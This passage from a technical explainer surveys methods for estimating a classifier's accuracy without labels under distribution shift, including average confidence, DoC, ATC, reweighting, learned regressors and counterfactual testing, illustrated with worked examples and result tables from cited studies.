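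But the gain can be small. In the two-class example without noise, ρ is about 0.4. With 200 labels and 9,800 unlabelled predictions, this correlation would narrow the interval from ±5.5 to ±5.1 points, equivalent to having about 237 labels. A correlation of 0.8 would narrow it to ±3.4 points, equivalent to about 540 labels. If noise has made confidence useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones, ρ is near zero and the interval is about as wide as the plain audit's.

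The basic version also requires the labelled cases to be randomly sampled from the same data as the unlabelled ones. Zou and colleagues extend it to covariate shift, but not to concept shift, so last year's labels can't replace a new audit when the meaning of the features may have changed. A hospital can meet the requirement by having a radiologist read 200 recent X-rays. This is harder for a bank, because a random sample of applicants includes some it would refuse, and it can only learn whether they would repay by lending to them.

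## Estimating accuracy without labels, and the limits of every estimate

An audit measures accuracy, but each one requires someone to label a few hundred predictions. Between audits, the owner of a classifier can estimate its accuracy from its outputs alone. Several formulas do this, and on many shifts they come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. In the two-class example at σ = 2, however, the three best-known formulas all show accuracy rising from 84.1% to about 89%, when it has fallen to 67.3%. No formula can be right for every kind of change, because different changes can produce identical unlabelled data.

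### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is mean confidence:

estimate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

where sᵢ is the confidence of prediction i. Researchers mostly use it as a crude baseline, but Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, gave it a proper justification. If a model is right on a share s of the predictions it makes with confidence s, averaging over all values of s shows that its accuracy equals its mean confidence. The estimate is then unbiased. Its variance is at most 1/(4n), so it settles on the true accuracy as predictions accumulate.

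The proof assumes the model is calibrated on the new data, and calibration on the old data doesn't guarantee this. In the two-class example at σ = 2, average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 0.893, which is 22 points too high. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed would give an error of only 17 points.

Kivimäki and colleagues also derive an interval for the estimate. They treat each prediction as a biased coin toss with probability sᵢ of being correct. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, a version of the binomial that allows a different probability for each toss. For 500 predictions in the two-class example, the 95% interval is about ±2.9 points on clean data and ±2.4 points at σ = 2. The noise makes the estimate look more precise, but the interval at σ = 2, 86.9% to 91.7%, is far from the true accuracy. The interval accounts for chance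 variation but not for miscalibration.

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the same idea to other measures. Suppose a model flags three loans as likely defaults, with default probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and passes two others, with default probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The expected number of defaults among the flagged loans is 2.4, so the estimated precision is 2.4/3 = 0.80. The passed loans add 0.5 expected defaults, so the estimated recall is 2.4/2.9 = 0.83. The expected number of repaid loans among those passed is 1.5, so the estimated accuracy is (2.4 + 1.5)/5 = 0.78, which is again the mean confidence. Two of the four researchers behind the 2025 analysis work for NannyML, a company whose open-source monitoring library uses CBPE. Their paper nevertheless criticises the library's error bands as far too wide.

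An average over all predictions can also hide poor performance on a rare class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates generalise poorly to imbalanced medical images, and gives each class its own calibration parameters. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) monitors safety classifiers with a separate estimate for each verdict. These estimates also depend on calibration, and the paper warns that a calibration function fitted on labels from one period may not hold after the traffic changes.

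### Difference of confidences and thresholded confidence

If a model was already overconfident in testing, an obvious correction is to subtract the confidence gap found there. This gives the difference of confidences (DoC), from Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*:

estimate = old accuracy − (old mean confidence − new mean confidence)

The formula assumes that accuracy changes by as much as average confidence does. In the two-class example, accuracy and average confidence were both 0.841 on the old data, so the estimate is 0.841 − (0.841 − 0.893) = 0.893, the same as the new average confidence.

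The correction helps only if the gap keeps its sign and stays more than half its old size. If the gap grows from 10 points to 15, average confidence is wrong by 15 points and DoC by 5. DoC also does better if the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, since average confidence is then wrong by 8 points and DoC by 2. The condition given by Kivimäki and colleagues, that the gap has to grow, is therefore too strict. DoC can do worse than average confidence for the newer, underconfident image models. In the earlier example, damage lowered a network's accuracy from 86% to 50% and its confidence from 77% to 50%. Average confidence gives the correct accuracy in that case, but DoC gives 59%.

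Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, ignores how confident each prediction is and only counts how many pass a threshold:

1. On labelled held-out data, choose the threshold t so that the share of predictions with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On the new data, use the share of predictions with confidence above t as the estimate of accuracy.

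The method assumes that the share of predictions below the threshold still matches the share of wrong predictions after the shift. The predictions below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones.

In the two-class example, 15.9% of clean rows are misclassified, and the same share lie within 0.328 of zero, where confidence is below 0.658. ATC counts the rows in this region as errors. At σ = 2, only 10.6% of noisy rows lie there, so the accuracy estimate is 89.4%. The noise moves rows out of this region while causing more errors outside it.

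Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one artificial setting, where a linear classifier uses a reliable feature and a misleading one that usually agrees with the label. If the misleading feature agrees with the label less often in the new data, accuracy falls and ATC tracks it exactly. But if the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Two tests with different winners

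Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on image and text classifiers. They included a fourth method, which trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the networks agree. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
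|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, other digit collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 2.4 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

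ATC wins every row, often by a wide margin. Its largest errors are on new subgroups, where the classes stay the same but their members are of kinds missing from the training data, as if a network that had learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels now had to recognise huskies. An average error of 14.5 points is too large for most monitoring. (In the two-class example, models trained on enough clean data give identical predictions, so the agreement method would estimate 100% at every noise level.)

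Kivimäki and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking. They trained seven kinds of model, none of them neural networks, on two artificial features. Then they raised the share of hard-to-classify rows from 20% to 60% without changing P(y | x), and estimated accuracy on batches of 500 rows. When the best boundary between the classes was a straight line, the average errors with calibrated confidence were 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC. For a circular pattern, the errors were 4.2, 4.3 and 12.6. Chance alone produces an error of about one point in a batch of that size, so average confidence could hardly have done better with the straight boundary.

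The two rankings probably differ because ATC exaggerates a fall in confidence. Suppose a shift lowers the confidence of some predictions from 0.95 to 0.60, which is below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, accuracy on those predictions falls by 35 points, but ATC now counts all of them as wrong. In a simulation with calibrated confidence, Kivimäki and colleagues found that ATC underestimated accuracy by more as the shift grew. An image network's confidence typically falls too little under shift, so exaggerating the fall is a useful correction. ATC also requires confidence to vary smoothly. It was wrong by 22 to 28 points for an uncalibrated nearest-neighbour model on the straight-line problem, because that model's confidence is a share of votes and takes only a few values.

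The error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy depended almost entirely on calibration. Across all models and shifts, its correlation with the calibration error was 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circular pattern. To know whether to trust average confidence, an owner therefore has to know whether the model is calibrated on the new data, which again requires labels.

### Reweighting for covariate shift

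Average confidence can be a poor estimate of accuracy even when P(y | x) stays the same. In the circular problem, logistic regression's accuracy fell to 51.8% at the strongest shift, and average confidence overestimated it by 27 points, although Kivimäki and colleagues had calibrated the model on the original mix of rows. For XGBoost, the estimate was off by one point. A linear model can't represent a circle, so it gives similar confidence to easy and hard rows. Calibration can make such a model's average confidence match its accuracy on the original mix, but not on a new one.

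Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a confidence of 0.8, and is right on 70% of young applicants and 90% of older ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the share of young applicants then rises to 90%, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 72%, but mean confidence stays at 80%.

Reweighting uses the old labelled rows, but counts each one according to how common such rows have become:

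estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

where cᵢ is 1 if the model was right on old row i and 0 if it was wrong. In the example, young applicants get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and older ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives the correct 72%. With many features nobody knows the two densities, so the usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell old rows from new ones and derive the weights from its probabilities.

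Reweighting assumes that P(y | x) stays the same and that the old data cover every region where new rows fall. The first assumption fails in the two-class example. Even with unlimited data, reweighting would give an accuracy estimate of 0.893 at σ = 2, because it assigns the error rates of clean readings to noisy ones. With limited data, the second assumption fails too. About 10% of the noisy rows lie more than 4 units from zero, compared with one clean row in 740, so a few old rows would get enormous weights and largely determine the estimate.

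Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, introduced Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation for this situation. The method covers binary classifiers on tabular data. Kivimäki and colleagues cite this work as a promising way to keep a model calibrated under covariate shift. A developer can also do this by using weights when fitting the calibration function. In the bank's case, the refitted function would turn a confidence of 0.8 into 0.72, and the mean of the corrected confidences would then be right.

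How the weights are calculated matters. Garg and colleagues tested a version that compares old and new data only by the model's confidence. Its estimates were about as accurate as those from average confidence, with an error of 10.1 points on damaged ImageNet photographs and 27.0 on the new subgroups of Living-17. If the bank's model gives everyone a confidence of 0.8, this version can't detect that the applicants have become younger.

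### Learning the relation from simulated damage

The estimators above fix the relation between confidence and accuracy in advance. An alternative is to learn it, using the same kind of data that a noise test produces:

1. Take held-out rows with known labels and corrupt copies of them in many ways and at many strengths.
2. Run the frozen model on each corrupted copy, and record its accuracy along with a summary of its outputs, such as mean confidence.
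3. Train a regressor, a model that predicts a number, to predict accuracy from the summary.
4. Apply the regressor to the outputs on new, unlabelled data.

Schelter and colleagues (2020) and Deng and Zheng (2021) developed early versions of this approach. It has a clear advantage in the two-class example, where a regressor trained on the mean confidence and accuracy at each noise level would learn that accuracy falls as confidence rises. At σ = 2, it would predict the correct accuracy of 67.3%.

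The estimate's reliability then depends on whether the new data have changed in one of the ways that the developer simulated. Guillory and colleagues tested this by training linear regressors on some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C and applying them to three other groups of data: kinds of corruption not used in training, natural shifts such as new photographs and sketches, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that other researchers had chosen because a classifier got them wrong. They used 12 networks and compared several summaries of the data, including the fall in mean confidence and the Fréchet distance. The Fréchet distance, which Deng and Zheng had also used, compares the means and covariances of a network's internal features.

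| Estimate | Error on new kinds of corruption | Error on natural shifts | Error on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 33 points | 23 points | 87 points |
| Average confidence | 7.6 points | 9.2 points | 47.6 points |
| Regressor on the fall in confidence | 3.9 points | 5.0 points | 38.9 points |

On new kinds of corruption, the regressor's error was half that of average confidence, although it did worse on two of the eight kinds, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. On ImageNet-A it was wrong by nearly 39 points. Training it on natural shifts instead of artificial ones lowered this to 29 points, but an error that large still makes the estimate useless for deciding whether to keep a model running.

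The Fréchet distance gave the more worrying result. On new kinds of corruption, it tied with the fall in confidence for first place, at 3.9 points. On natural shifts, it did worse than using average confidence, which needs no regressor. A developer who tested only on held-out corruptions, which seems a reasonable precaution, would have had no reason to prefer the fall in confidence to the Fréchet distance.

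Garg and colleagues found a similar limit with new subgroups. On Living-17, they trained a regressor on shifted images of familiar subgroups and applied it to new ones. This lowered DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without a regressor. The line the regressor had learned did not fit the new subgroups because their relation between confidence and accuracy was different.

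The regressor's advantage over average confidence also depended on how the model was trained. It shrank sharply for networks trained on artificially altered images, and disappeared for one of them. Guillory and colleagues suggest that simulated damage is less informative about such networks because they have learned to handle it.

### Different changes with the same outputs

The table below shows the estimators' results for four changes in the two-class example. The regressor was trained only on added noise, and its only input is mean confidence.

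| What changed | True accuracy | Average confidence and DoC | Thresholded confidence | Regressor trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise, σ = 2 | 0.673 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.673 |
| The feature itself spread out in the same way, old rule holds | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.673 |
| Class means moved from ±1 to ±1.49, no noise | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.673 |
| Every reading 1 unit too high | 0.739 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.760 |

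In the third row the classes have moved apart, which makes the problem easier and raises accuracy to about 93%. Mean confidence is 0.893, the same as under the noise, and the regressor's estimate is 26 points too low. In the fourth row the estimate is only two points off, although the regressor was not trained on constant offsets. This close estimate is luck, because nothing in the training data shows which unfamiliar changes the regressor will handle well.

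A regressor with more detailed information could distinguish the third row from the first. Under the noise, 10% of predictions have a confidence above 0.9996, compared with 0.6% when the class means move apart. More detail would not help distinguish the first row from the second, because the feature has the same distribution in both. Any method that uses only unlabelled data must therefore give the same estimate for these two rows, and even an estimate of 78.3%, midway between the two true accuracies, would be wrong by 11 points for both.

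Garg and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose we know the old distribution of features and labels, and the new distribution of features, perfectly. We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for the new P(y | x). No single method therefore works for all kinds of shift. More old data or more unlabeled new data wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that we know both distributions perfectly.

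Half of a clinic's patients are ill. A medical test is positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so 55% of results are positive, and a model that predicts "ill" after every positive result and "healthy" after every negative one is right 85% of the time. Later, 76% of results are positive. Illness may have become more common, while the test works as before on both groups. Then 80% of patients are ill, and the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88%. Or more people may now test positive, while each result means the same as before. Then a patient with a positive result is ill with probability 0.45/0.55 = 0.818, one with a negative result is healthy with probability 0.40/0.45 = 0.889, and the model's accuracy is 0.76 × 0.818 + 0.24 × 0.889 = 83.5%. The test results are identical in both cases, but accuracy rises in the first and falls in the second. A different standard estimator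 is correct in each case, and the clinic can't choose between them without knowing what changed.

The theorem covers methods that must work for any classifier. Estimating one particular classifier's accuracy may take less information, because that accuracy depends only on how often the predicted class is right. Estimates can also be useful despite the theorem. ATC's estimates were off by 2 to 4 points on most of the shifts in Garg and colleagues' test, and average confidence worked with XGBoost. In each case, though, the data happened to satisfy an assumption that the unlabelled inputs couldn't confirm.

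Later work mostly tries to state the assumption openly or find a weaker one. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes "sparse joint shift", in which the labels and a small number of features change together, and shows that accuracy remains identifiable under some further conditions. When a few features shift and the classifier is linear, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.848, against about 0.14 for two versions of that earlier method. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) estimates the missing labels from the old ones and then calculates how much each feature's shift contributes to the expected loss. It acknowledges that its assumption may seem restrictive, but argues that label-free estimation is feasible only with some additional constraints.

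Applied papers have reached the same view. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that average confidence can make a detector look better than it is, and that ATC can also be substantially biased. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on risk-decision systems, confidence-based estimates fail under concept shift. It adds that monitoring in small steps can be reliable if the shift is gradual and smooth, but not if it is abrupt. A slow decline in people's ability to repay might meet that condition, but a change in the legal definition of default wouldn't because it would be abrupt.

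### A foundation model as a second opinion

One way round the limit is to bring in knowledge that neither the classifier nor its old data contain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a foundation model for this. Their reasoning is that a classifier's own outputs become biased under shift, while a model trained on very broad data may still recognise the objects. Their method has four steps:

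1. Ask a model such as CLIP how well each new image matches the name of each class. Its raw scores are nearly equal across classes, so divide them by a temperature, chosen to make its probabilities as similar as possible to the classifier's.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, with more weight on whichever model is more confident.
3. Score each image by how closely the classifier's own probabilities agree with this average.
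4. Choose a threshold on labelled old data, as in ATC, and count the new images at or below it as errors.

With CLIP, the new method's average error across 18 datasets was 6.53 points, slightly below the 6.72 of the best existing method, which uses optimal transport and a threshold. With SigLIP, another foundation model, the new method's error was 7.32, higher than the older method's. The new method came first on 6 of the 18 datasets.

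The second opinion isn't fully independent of the classifier. Step 1 copies the classifier's level of confidence, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is typically somewhat too high under shift, and step 2 lets an overconfident classifier outweigh the foundation model. The two models may also fail on the same images, for example when noise has hidden the object. The approach also needs inputs that a general model can recognise by name. CLIP has learned what a husky looks like, but there is no comparable general knowledge for interpreting a row of 50 anonymous measurements from one company's sensors. Li and colleagues tested the approach only on images.

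### Reproducing the change that happened

The system that produces the data can also supply some of the missing knowledge. A company often can't observe its labels, but it can record that a table failed to load or that a sensor needs repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data.

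Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Suppose recorded listening activity drops. If people are really listening less, more of them will cancel. If the software has instead failed to match some users with their listening history and filled in zeros, those users are no more likely to cancel than before. The recorded activity can look the same in both cases.

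Leest and colleagues simulated each change and tested two estimators on it. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport, as they use it, assumes that only the recording has changed. It pairs each new row with old labelled rows and carries the labels over. The table shows the average error in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
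|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed match, zeros filled in | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works for the change it assumes but is worse than no estimate for the other change. When both changes occur together, assuming that nothing changed works better than either estimator.

Their own method reproduces both changes on old labeled data. If 60% of ages are now missing, the tester deletes a matching share of ages from the old rows and fills the gaps as the live system does. The tester then reweights the old rows to match the new population, using only features that the fault hasn't affected, runs the model, and compares its predictions with the old labels.

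In the two-class example, if a maintenance log showed that the instrument's random error had risen to σ = 2, the owner would add that noise to the old rows and measure an accuracy of 67.3%. This is an ordinary noise test, except that the noise level comes from the log. If the log showed no fault, the owner would reweight the old rows instead and get 89.3%. The owner needs the log because the two cases can't be distinguished from the unlabelled readings alone.

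Leest and colleagues tested the method on the 12 public datasets of the TableShift benchmark and on three datasets that run over time, adding faults of their own to the real differences between populations. When values were missing, the average errors in estimated accuracy were as follows:

| Data | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
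| TableShift | 3.4 points | 2.6 points | 5.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Subscription cancellations | 13.5 points | 4.9 points | 6.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The combined method was also best in most of the other comparisons. One exception was the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error (2.9 points against 3.4). The experiment was also easier than real use would be, because the faults were simulated and the method usually had a correct record of each one. When four faults occurred at once and the records covered only some of them, the error grew with the number of faults left out. Leest and colleagues didn't test what happens when a record is wrong.

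The tester can also use this procedure to estimate how much a repair would help, by running it once with all current faults and once with one of them removed. In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, a failed match affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how the system labelled payment methods mattered more. By week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity record would have lowered the F1 score. The company could not have ranked these repairs from a drift alarm alone.

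In week 8 of the simulation, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it. Performance also fell without the added faults, and the fall coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who cancelled from the week before. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Their reweighting assumes that subscribers with the same unaffected features still cancel at the same rate, so if that rate changed, the method could not reproduce the change. The labels arrive after 37 days, so the company would not have learned of the fall until then.
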